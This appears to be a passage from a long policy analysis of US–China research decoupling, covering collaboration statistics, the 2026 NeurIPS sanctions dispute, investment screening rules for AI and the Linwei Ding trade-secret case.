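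The same scientists also changed topics more. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the mix of journals each scientist cited in new papers with the mix in earlier ones. Their example is Gang Chen, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists who changed topics lost less funding than those who did not, but mainly if they were senior, were not of Asian descent, or worked in less sensitive fields. In fields such as nanotechnology and electronic sensors, changing topics was associated with even larger losses. Scientists choose whether to change topics, so the difference may partly reflect who had good alternatives.

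By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the scientists with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the others. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the group with Chinese partners, but 64 per cent of those in the group who stopped publishing.

The 17.5 per cent figure is a good estimate of how far the two groups diverged, but the cause of the divergence is less certain. The year effect controls for the pandemic only if the pandemic disrupted both groups equally, and China kept its borders almost closed until January 2023, which disrupted researchers with projects there more. Those researchers were also the most likely to receive job offers from Chinese universities, and professors who move to China usually give up their federal grants. Because grants are competitive, money that one group failed to win may have gone to the other, which would widen the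 gap without reducing American research by the same amount.

Scientists may have received less grant funding because they applied for less. Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, and the share was higher in engineering and computer science. Most of this group (84 per cent) feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, as the disclosure cases had given them reason to. Of all respondents, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, though 89 per cent still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. The respondents were volunteers, and Xie and colleagues warn that this probably exaggerates the effect of the China Initiative. Anti-Asian hostility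 during the pandemic also frightened people. Asked why they felt unsafe, almost as many respondents named hate and violence (65 per cent) as named government investigations (67 per cent).

Reviewers may also have given funding applications lower scores. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* describes two randomised survey experiments, one with 7,154 scientists in the United States. The experiments found that geopolitical pressure affects the judgements of the people who decide what gets funded. If so, part of the loss does not depend on investigations or written rules and could continue after they end.

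### Chinese scientists with American partners

Supporters of restrictions could accept all these losses if China lost more. Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans and had no Americans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by about 6 per cent relative to the second group's, and its papers in top journals by about 9 per cent. Researchers in the first group found new co-authors as easily as before, but these were less accomplished on average. The losses were largest for the strongest researchers, in fields that Americans dominated, and where the American co-author had played a leading role in the joint papers.

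The pandemic distorts this comparison less, because everyone in it worked in China and faced the same closed borders. The comparison measures the combined effect of all the restrictions that began in 2018, including investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Li and Wang (2024) used a similar design and found a considerably smaller effect.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that China published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of about 72,000, because it lost American co-authors. The estimated loss is probably too high, since it attributes the whole fall in joint papers after 2018 to American policy, although the pandemic must have caused some of it. By the same method, China's total output was only about 4 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The loss was real, but too small to stop either number from rising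 each year. It was spread across chemistry, medicine and many other fields, and nobody has shown that it delayed a weapon.

*Building a Wall Around Science*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that scientists in China now cite American research less often, while Americans cite Chinese research about as much as before. It also found that productivity among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 per cent. The paper's authors saw no clear winner, according to Fortune (2024). One of them, Britta Glennon, told Knowledge at Wharton that the tensions were "very much mutual". China also limits what researchers may share and where they may travel.

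### Fewer joint papers

Every long-running count of joint American and Chinese papers starts to fall at about the same time. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (Kitajima and Okamura, 2023) reports that the two countries' research drew together for decades and then began to separate, and it cites earlier work that dates the change to around 2019. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told The Wire China that collaboration in AI peaked in 2019.

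| Series | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Cai | US–China papers as a share of the world's papers | 2.71% (2019) | 2.36% (2021) |
| Wagner and Cai | Papers with a US co-author as a share of China's papers | 12% (2016) | 8% (2021) |
| ASPI | Share of China's international collaborations in critical technologies that involve US scientists | Nearly half (2016) | Just over a quarter (2024) |

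Wagner and Cai argue that politics mattered more than the pandemic because the fall began in 2019. Their figures do not support that timing well, since the joint share was still rising in 2019 and dropped in 2020 and 2021. Their comparison with Europe is more persuasive. Chinese papers with European co-authors kept increasing through the pandemic, though more slowly, and they would probably have fallen too if the pandemic had been the main cause.

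ASPI finds that US–China "collaboration intensity" is drifting back to its 2005 level, and a good deal of that decline comes from growth in China's research output. ASPI calculates intensity by dividing joint papers by the geometric average of the two countries' total output. If each country publishes 100 papers and they write ten together, the intensity is 10 per cent. If China then doubles its output and the number of joint papers stays the same, the intensity falls to about 7 per cent. But the volume of joint work has also fallen since 2019, so China's growth does not explain all of the decline. The United States is still China's largest research partner.

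Wagner (2026), in *Security crackdowns on science collaboration backfired in a surprising way*, found in eight years of data on 27 fields that China's international co-authorship fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in sensitive fields such as physics and materials science, and by 8 to 24 points in nursing and dentistry. Scientists at the research frontier kept collaborating and described their work differently. Whole fields are a crude measure, because physics includes cosmology as well as semiconductors, and these figures cover China's partners everywhere. Still, policies to stop China from exploiting foreign research seem to be missing their target. ASPI takes the decline as a sign that they are working, but if they were, the sharpest falls should be in the fields with military uses.

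Chinese officials blame the US government for the decline. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attributes it to the China Initiative and cites a fall of 6.4 per cent between 2017 and 2023 in the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors. The figure is probably in percentage points, since Wagner and Cai's series had already dropped by a third in 2021.

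### Who left and who stayed

Chinese scientists were returning home in growing numbers long before the Initiative. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to compare the number returning each year with the 2005–2010 average. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning was already four to five times that average. It then rose faster, reaching five to six times the average by 2021, except in the life sciences. China had spent those years offering money, prestige and well-equipped laboratories, so most of the increase would probably have happened without the Initiative, which can explain at most the acceleration. The number who returned was also very small compared with the number who stayed.

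A few of those who returned to China were prominent in AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return, and later headed Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article widely shared on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending such people back. However, most of the Chinese AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang tracked stayed at US institutions.

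More researchers seem to have stayed away from the United States than left it. *Building a Wall Around Science*, which uses more than 800,000 résumés, estimates that ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Together, these declines would leave the country with about 18 per cent fewer new ethnically Chinese scientists. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China in 2026 that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. Some of those students may prefer to stay in China because the two universities are now among the best places in the world to study AI.

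*China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, September 2026) reported that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, and that Peking and Tsinghua top the ranking of institutions where they work. China could gain this lead without any researchers moving between countries. It trains far more of them than it did, and if more start their careers at home, the American share falls even if almost everyone already working in the United States stays.

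### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

An American foundation runs NeurIPS, the conference whose papers are used in most counts of AI talent, and must obey US sanctions wherever the conference meets. On 23 March 2026 the foundation said in a newly published handbook that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). It was the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

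The problem arose because the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers more restrictions than the conference has to follow, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Americans may have almost no dealings with anyone on the Treasury's strictest list, Specially Designated Nationals, which includes drug traffickers and terrorist groups. Another list only forbids Americans to invest in the securities of certain Chinese companies, among them Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. The search tool returns names from both lists, so the handbook in effect treated the investment ban as a ban on reviewing papers. A summary attached to Caixin's article similarly confused the lists and put Huawei on the strictest one.

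Chinese organisations reacted within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference. The next day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main scientific body, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott (The Star, 2026, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*). Two Tencent researchers declined senior roles at the conference. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to any listed organisation, refused to review.

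The organisers reversed the policy on 27 March, after four days. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, noted that the reversal came soon after the federation's boycott call. Legal precedent also supported the organisers. In 2004 the Treasury had reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran, so ordinary peer review and copy-editing could continue. A foundation that fears penalties still has reason to read a sanctions rule too broadly. The professor who could no longer find applicants from Tsinghua said of dealings with China in general that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

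CAST's *Statement* (2026), issued on the day of the apology, ended its funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to conferences in China and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. CAST also stopped counting papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. Weeks later, The Wire China found that CAST was standing by these decisions. A Chinese scientist who had helped to run past reviews said that many colleagues would not submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. National bodies had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

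Such pressure does not always work. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI, another large AI conference, in its rankings. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), reports that Chinese researchers still submitted no fewer papers than before, and more than anyone else. Visa problems kept many of them from attending, but the conference was in Germany, so American visa policy was not the cause.

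NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris, and its organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), names Liu Tie-Yan, who spent much of his career at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, as the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China. One invitation and a few committee seats are weak evidence of how many others stayed away. A better guide would be to compare the number of accepted papers with 2025, when China overtook the United States in papers presented and, as KrASIA reported, Tsinghua ranked above Google as the most common author affiliation.

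## Screening investment in and out of the United States

An investor who buys part of a technology company may get to see its plans, question its engineers and help choose its managers. Know-how can pass in either direction through this relationship without anyone sending a controlled file, so the United States also screens investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American companies, and since January 2025 the Treasury has restricted some American investment in Chinese ones. Both systems cover deals, so they don't apply to most of the researchers affected by the visa limits and the China Initiative.

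### Minority stakes in American companies

Until 2018, CFIUS, a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, could review a deal only if it might give a foreigner control of an American business. An investor who bought a small stake and a seat on the board usually escaped review. Congress closed much of this gap with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which it passed alongside the export law of August 2018. CFIUS can now review a stake of almost any size in a company that deals with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so only if the stake gives the investor a board seat or the right to observe board meetings, a part in important decisions about those assets, or access to non-public technical information. This information includes the methods needed to develop a critical technology, but not financial results.

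In the online Code of Federal Regulations, *Mandatory declarations* gives the example of a foreign company that buys 4 per cent of an American manufacturer of a critical technology and gains the right to send an observer to board meetings. CFIUS can review that purchase. In another example, a fund is exempt from filing a declaration because of who manages it, but one of its foreign backers receives the American company's technical information. That backer must file its own declaration, even though the fund made the investment.

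Most filings are voluntary. A pilot programme that began in November 2018 made some compulsory, according to the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). From February 2020 the requirement depended on whether the American company had a connection with one of 27 listed industries. Later that year the Treasury Department replaced the industry list with a test based on export controls. Kelley Drye's *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology Filings* explains that a filing is compulsory if the American company would need an export licence to transfer its technology to the foreign buyer. The parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal.

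The new test made CFIUS screening more precise. A maker of sensitive sensors and a maker of ordinary thermometers may belong to the same industry, but only the first needs a licence to share its designs. Lawyers writing on LexBlog expected fewer compulsory filings as a result. But the test also brought the gaps in the export control list into investment screening.

Suppose a private Chinese fund wants to buy 4 per cent of an American start-up, with a board observer and access to its unpublished method for training language models. The method is not on the control list, so it is classified as EAR99 and is not a critical technology. If the start-up also has no sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure, CFIUS cannot review the stake. If the fund instead bought the whole company, CFIUS could review the purchase, but the parties would not have to file. If the start-up designed advanced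 chips that need a licence for export to China, even the 4 per cent stake would require a filing.

Under FIRRMA, anything that BIS controls under section 1758 of the export law is a critical technology, so BIS's failure to list AI algorithms weakened both laws. The timing of a listing also matters. In another of the regulation's examples, the parties do not have to file when an American company's product is added to a control list after they sign a binding agreement but before they complete the deal. If BIS lists software years after its invention, much of the investment may already have taken place.

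### The order and rule on money going out

In 2018, Congress dropped the idea of reviewing American investment abroad. President Biden revived it in August 2023 with an executive order covering investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) set out the detailed rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025.

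Officials do not normally review deals in advance under the programme, although lawyers sometimes call it a "reverse CFIUS". The rule bans some investments and requires notice of others within 30 days of completion. An investor can ask for an exemption on national-interest grounds. The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, to American companies, and to anyone in the United States. They must also report notifiable deals by foreign companies they control, and take all reasonable steps to stop those companies from making banned ones.

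The US outbound investment rule covers buying shares, certain loans that work like shares, joint ventures, and building new operations in China. Microsoft founded its Beijing laboratory in 1998 without any such check. An American company opening a similar laboratory now might have to notify the Treasury or abandon the plan, depending on which systems the laboratory would develop. Buying publicly traded shares is exempt unless the buyer gets more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder. Limited partners, who put money into a fund without managing it, are also exempt if they invest no more than $2 million or if the fund promises not to use their money for a covered deal.

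For AI, the rule's criteria are what a system is for and how much computation was used to train it. The table takes the criteria for a ban from Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, the lower compute threshold from the National Law Review, and the other notifiable uses from the Taiwanese journalist 方's *美財政部對外投資安全計畫首開罰 業者對中敏感技術投資面臨高額監管* (2026).

| Criterion | Investment banned if the company develops a system that is | Notice required if the system is not in the banned group but is |
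|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Designed only for such a use, or intended by the company for one | Designed for such a use, even if it has others |
| Other uses | No ban | Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |
| Training compute | Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Trained with more than 10²³ operations |
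| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations | Trained with more than 10²³ operations |

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication), where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold at which an investor must notify the Treasury. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴, so notice is required. With 200 billion weights and the same number of tokens, the total is about 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the investment is illegal.

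These thresholds, like the 40-bit limit on encryption keys, are easy to state but become outdated. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary commercial models exceed them, while better training methods let developers build stronger models that stay below them.

### An American fund in Hangzhou

Suppose a San Francisco venture fund wants to pay $5 million for 8 per cent of a private company in Hangzhou that makes software for warehouse robots. Because the fund is an American investor buying unlisted shares in a Chinese company, and neither of the exemptions above applies, it must find out what the company develops.

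The company says that it trained its model with 8 × 10²² operations and has no military or police customers. The fund may buy the shares but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completion because the system is intended to control robots. The amount of compute alone would be too low to require notice. The purchase would be illegal if the company meant to sell the system to the Chinese army, regardless of compute, or if it had trained a general model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, even one for writing advertisements.

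The fund cannot rely on the company's word alone. The Treasury expects a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which includes asking questions, seeking contractual assurances, searching public information and noticing evasive answers. If the army contract comes a year later and the fund had no reason to expect it, the original purchase remains legal, but the fund could not legally buy more shares.

The first penalty under the programme involved a similar company, the Shanghai robotics firm Noematrix. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that a Chinese fund belonging to Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix in April 2025. Amidi was required to notify the Treasury but did not. The Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026 and announced it that October, according to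 Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). The $200,000 fine was more than twice the investment, which would have been legal if Amidi had reported it.

### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

On 18 December 2025 Congress put the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). Until then it had rested on emergency powers and an executive order, so a president could have ended it without Congress. The Act also extended the programme to sectors such as hypersonic systems and to more countries. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists these as Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela while the Maduro regime held power. The law lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to the Military.com article *COINS Act* (2026).

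The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the 2025 rule applies in the meantime, as Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains. The Treasury published a proposal on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) describes the main change for AI, a ban on investing in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system". A system need not be especially intelligent to qualify, because the definition includes anything that runs on a model, from agent software to drones and industrial robots, as Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains. The proposal would also remove the compute thresholds, because the technology is changing too fast for one number to identify advanced models.

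*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases. The San Francisco fund could no longer buy into the robot company, and a company such as Amidi could not make its $92,478 investment even if it notified the Treasury.

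In 2024 the Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector but decided against it. It estimated that the economic impact would be "significantly greater", and it wanted to avoid covering systems with only commercial uses. AI models have since become more general, which strengthens the case for a broad rule, because a model sold for office work can also help someone write malicious code. But that is not a reason to apply the same ban to software with a single narrow use, such as sorting fruit.

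The proposal would also cover companies outside China. A start-up would count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen or organisation could direct its management, or if its main business activities were in China. Rhodium Group thinks the second test targets cases like Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore. The first test could discourage American funds from backing a Chinese founder in London who has no business in China, much as the deemed export rule can lead employers to avoid Chinese engineers.

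### How much American money went to Chinese AI

CSET used the commercial database Crunchbase to count investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021.

| CSET's count, 2015–2021 | Figure |
|---|---|
| US investors | 167 |
| Deals with a US investor | 401 of 2,299 (17%) |
| Chinese companies that received these investments | 251 |
| Total value of those deals | $40.2 billion of $110 billion (37%) |
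| Share of the 401 deals at the venture stage | 91% |

The $40.2 billion includes all investors' money in those 401 deals, and CSET could not tell how much of it was American. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the total includes the whole $100 million. The average deal with an American investor was worth about $100 million, compared with about $37 million for deals without one. That does not show that Americans brought in more money, because large rounds have more investors and so are more likely to include an American.

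CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) reports that 243 US investors put $40.29 billion into 474 companies through 760 deals from 2015 to 2023. The dollar total is almost exactly the same as CSET's, but the number of deals is nearly twice as high. The two counts must have used different methods, so the difference between them does not measure investment after 2021.

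The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises* reports that US venture capitalists have sharply cut their investments in Chinese start-ups as US-China relations have worsened. The new rule is unlikely to have caused all of the decline, since investors also faced political criticism at home and regulation in China.

The Treasury's records cannot yet show how far investment fell. The department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the programme received about 100 notifications in roughly its first 21 months, or about 57 a year. That matches the annual rate of AI deals in CSET's count, but the notifications also cover semiconductors and leave out banned investments and AI deals that meet none of the criteria. The rate is also far below the 318 potentially covered deals a year that the Treasury used to estimate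 costs, though it regarded that figure as an upper limit on notifications.

### What investors bring besides money

The 2023 order is based on the claim that American investors bring "intangible benefits" as well as capital. The Treasury lists standing, help with management, access to markets and further finance, and introductions to other investors and potential employees. CSET adds mentorship and coaching. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* reports that CSET's Emily Weinstein described an early American investment as a stamp of approval that attracts other money. That approval matters most before a company has a product, when other investors have little else to judge it by.

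Very little of the help that investors give companies is technical know-how about AI. A venture capitalist can advise on hiring a sales director, but probably doesn't know how to keep a training run stable across ten thousand chips. If an investor passed on controlled technology, the export rules would already apply. Investors that are themselves technology companies are an exception, because they may have such know-how. Introductions to engineers are another, since an American partner who persuades an experienced researcher to join a Chinese start-up may transfer more know-how than he has himself.

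The evidence also has the same selection problem as studies of joint papers. If start-ups with famous American backers do well, the backers' advice may have helped them, or the backers may have picked companies that would have succeeded anyway. CSET's data record who took part in each deal but not what the investors did afterwards.

Investors who are barred from buying shares in a company can still advise it. The Information found that American venture capitalists were taking trips of several weeks to meet Chinese founders, even though they were investing much less. An investor without a stake has less reason to help, so the ban probably reduces mentoring. It may also reduce what Americans learn about Chinese companies, since shareholders see accounts and plans that visitors do not.

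### Whether other money takes its place

Martin Chorzempa and Emily Benson, two experts on economic policy, discussed the new order with Schneider and Hauser (2023) in *Outbound Investment Controls*. According to the interview, the key question is how much Chinese companies in sensitive sectors need American venture capital. Investment restrictions, like export controls on machines, are less effective when China can get the same thing from other countries, and many countries have capital to invest. The Treasury acknowledged in 2024 that investors from other countries, including some that are not American allies, might replace Americans in banned deals.

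Recent funding totals suggest that Chinese companies can manage without American investors. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) reports that China's AI sector raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first six months of 2026. That is more than the total value of the deals with American participation that CSET found over seven years. The boom has since slowed in at least one field. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* (2026), only two robotics and related companies had raised more than a billion yuan each since the start of October, compared with 25 such deals in the first half of the year.

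However, if frontier training keeps getting more expensive, money may matter more than any of the intangible benefits in the Treasury's list. China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026) summarises a Fortune commentary that calls finance a major obstacle for Chinese AI start-ups. American AI companies received more than $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026, and Chinese companies received far less. China's state-guided funds tend to favour later-stage companies, so they are a poor substitute for the early investments in which Americans specialised.

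But a start-up that is short of money can list its shares. The commentary notes that Chinese companies are listing early and that Hong Kong is an important source of foreign capital. Americans can generally buy those shares under the exemption for public securities. The exemption fits the Treasury's concern with intangible benefits, because buying listed shares brings no mentor or board seat, but it still lets American savings help pay for computing power.

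### Precision, cost and what escapes

Investment screening also doesn't cover most of the ways American and Chinese AI developed together. It does not affect a Chinese company that downloads American code, reads a NeurIPS paper or hires a graduate returning home from the United States. DeepSeek built its early models with money from a Chinese hedge fund, so a ban on American venture capital would not have stopped it. CFIUS reviews foreign stakes in existing American businesses, so a Chinese company that opens a new laboratory in California and recruits local engineers, as Baidu did, generally doesn't need its approval.

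The 2025 rule covers less than an export control on algorithms would, but it is more precise than such a control could easily be. Officials defined its scope by a company's product, the product's intended use and the computing power used to train it. This spared them from having to define a dangerous training method, a problem that Jason Matheny of CSET had raised in 2019. An investor can ask for the computing figure before investing, and is better placed than a customs officer to get an answer because the company wants the money. But the company may still lie about its military customers, or may not know what the Chinese state will later do with its system.

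The investment rule's direct cost is low. The Treasury estimated that investors would spend $4.2 million to $9.2 million a year on compliance, or about $13,000 to $29,000 for each of the 318 deals. By comparison, American satellite makers reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years because of export licensing. This comparison makes the investment rule look less costly than it is, because the Treasury's estimate covers legal work and paperwork but not profits from deals that never happened. Even so, requiring a fund to invest elsewhere does not take researchers away from laboratories.

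The Treasury expects the security benefits to outweigh the costs but says the benefits are difficult to quantify. Supporters such as Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, whom Wiseman and Tang quote, argue that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as a transfer of technology can. That is plausible for a drone company with few other backers, but much less so for one that state funds are eager to support.

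Difficulty enforcing a broader ban may also limit what it achieves. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff. CSET had advised the government to collect data first and restrict investment cautiously, because officials could not then monitor the flow of money. The notification requirement began to supply that data. A flat ban on AI investments would end notification for the deals it covers, and officials would have to look for violations among investors who no longer have any reason to report their deals.

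## Enforcement against technology theft and the copying of models

Export licences and investment rules both restrict dealings that may be harmless. The main alternative is to punish theft, which leaves people free to publish, change jobs and work with Chinese colleagues. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI technology. The Wire China reports that a prosecutor told the jurors at his trial that it was no crime to leave Google, start a company in China or want China to succeed, but that it was a crime to do so with technology stolen from Google. Officials can use this approach only when the technology is secret, someone owns it, and the person who took it is someone they can arrest.

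### Trade secrets and economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes covering the theft of trade secrets. Almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. An AI company's training method can qualify unless it has appeared in a conference paper or other publication.

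*Intellectual Property Violations and China* (Hickey and Hart, 2020) notes that American complaints about stolen technology concern private Chinese companies as well as the Chinese state. Whether a case involves a company or the state affects which crime prosecutors can prove, but it matters less for the two other remedies, a civil suit under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and sanctions under a 2023 law.

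| Remedy | Who acts | What they must establish besides a trade secret | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Federal prosecutors | Knowing, unauthorised taking, meant to benefit someone other than the owner, by a person who intended or knew that it would injure the owner | Up to 10 years in prison for each count |
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | Federal prosecutors | Knowing, unauthorised taking by a person who intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls | Up to 15 years in prison for each count |
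| Civil suit | The owner | That the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret and knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained it improperly | Damages and court orders |
| Sanctions | The president | That a foreign person knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft that threatens American security or the economy | Frozen property, financial restrictions or a visa ban |

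According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria held before Ding's trial that theft can be economic espionage even if no foreign government sponsored or coordinated it. In another case, the Second Circuit (2024) upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiring to commit economic espionage.

A technology's owner can bring a civil suit without persuading a prosecutor to take the case, and needs only to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. Motorola won hundreds of millions of dollars from the Chinese radio maker Hytera, which had hired Motorola engineers who brought thousands of documents with them. But an American judgment is less of a threat to a company with no property or customers outside China.

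The government can impose sanctions without a trial. The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) requires the president to report to Congress every year on foreign persons involved in significant thefts, and to choose at least five measures from a list for each entity named on that ground. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the State Department first used the law on 24 February 2026, more than three years after Congress passed it, against a Russian broker and two companies.

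### What Linwei Ding took and how Google found out

Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip design companies before Google hired him in 2019. A large AI model needs thousands of chips that work as one machine, and Ding worked on the software that makes this possible. Starting in May 2022, he copied material from Google's internal documents and uploaded it to a personal account. In about a year he took more than 1,000 files, totaling about 14,000 pages.

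Prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets in this material and grouped them into seven categories. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built with purchased chips, the software that coordinates both, and a custom networking card. Ding had taken technical information about the hardware and software used to train models, rather than a trained model.

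Within weeks of the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent five months in China and met investors on its behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He won a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, and told investors there in November that he was one of fewer than ten people who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

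Google had nearly caught him in December, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded more files. An investigator questioned him by video. Ding, who was in China, said he had no plans to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case without discovering the thousand earlier files. According to the indictment, Google's systems would raise an alarm if an employee's badge and computer appeared in different places. A colleague was scanning Ding's badge in California at his request, but nobody at Google acted on the mismatch.

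An outsider told Google about the Beijing presentation on about 29 December. Staff then searched the company's logs, which had already recorded the uploads. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

| Date | Event | Full months since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2023 | Google discovers the uploads | 19 |
| March 2024 | Grand jury charges Ding with four counts of theft | 21 |
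| February 2025 | New indictment: seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage | 32 |
| 29 January 2026 | Jury convicts him on all 14 counts | 44 |
| 20 August 2026 | Judge acquits him of economic espionage | 50 |
| 1 September 2026 | Judge sentences him for theft | 51 |
| 19 October 2026 | State Department sanctions Zhisuan and four other entities | 52 |

### The verdict, the acquittal and the sentence

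According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyers said that the files were personal notes and that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone, but they showed that he had downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. The jury convicted him after deliberating for about three hours.

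The espionage convictions failed because of timing. Prosecutors had charged Ding with thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. In Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria says he finds it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the autumn. The December download came after September, but prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as a separate theft. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found that Ding by then intended to make money from the Chinese government, but saw no sign that he meant to give it trade secrets.

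Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Federal guidelines tie sentences for theft largely to financial loss. The defence argued that Google had lost nothing and asked for three months of home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

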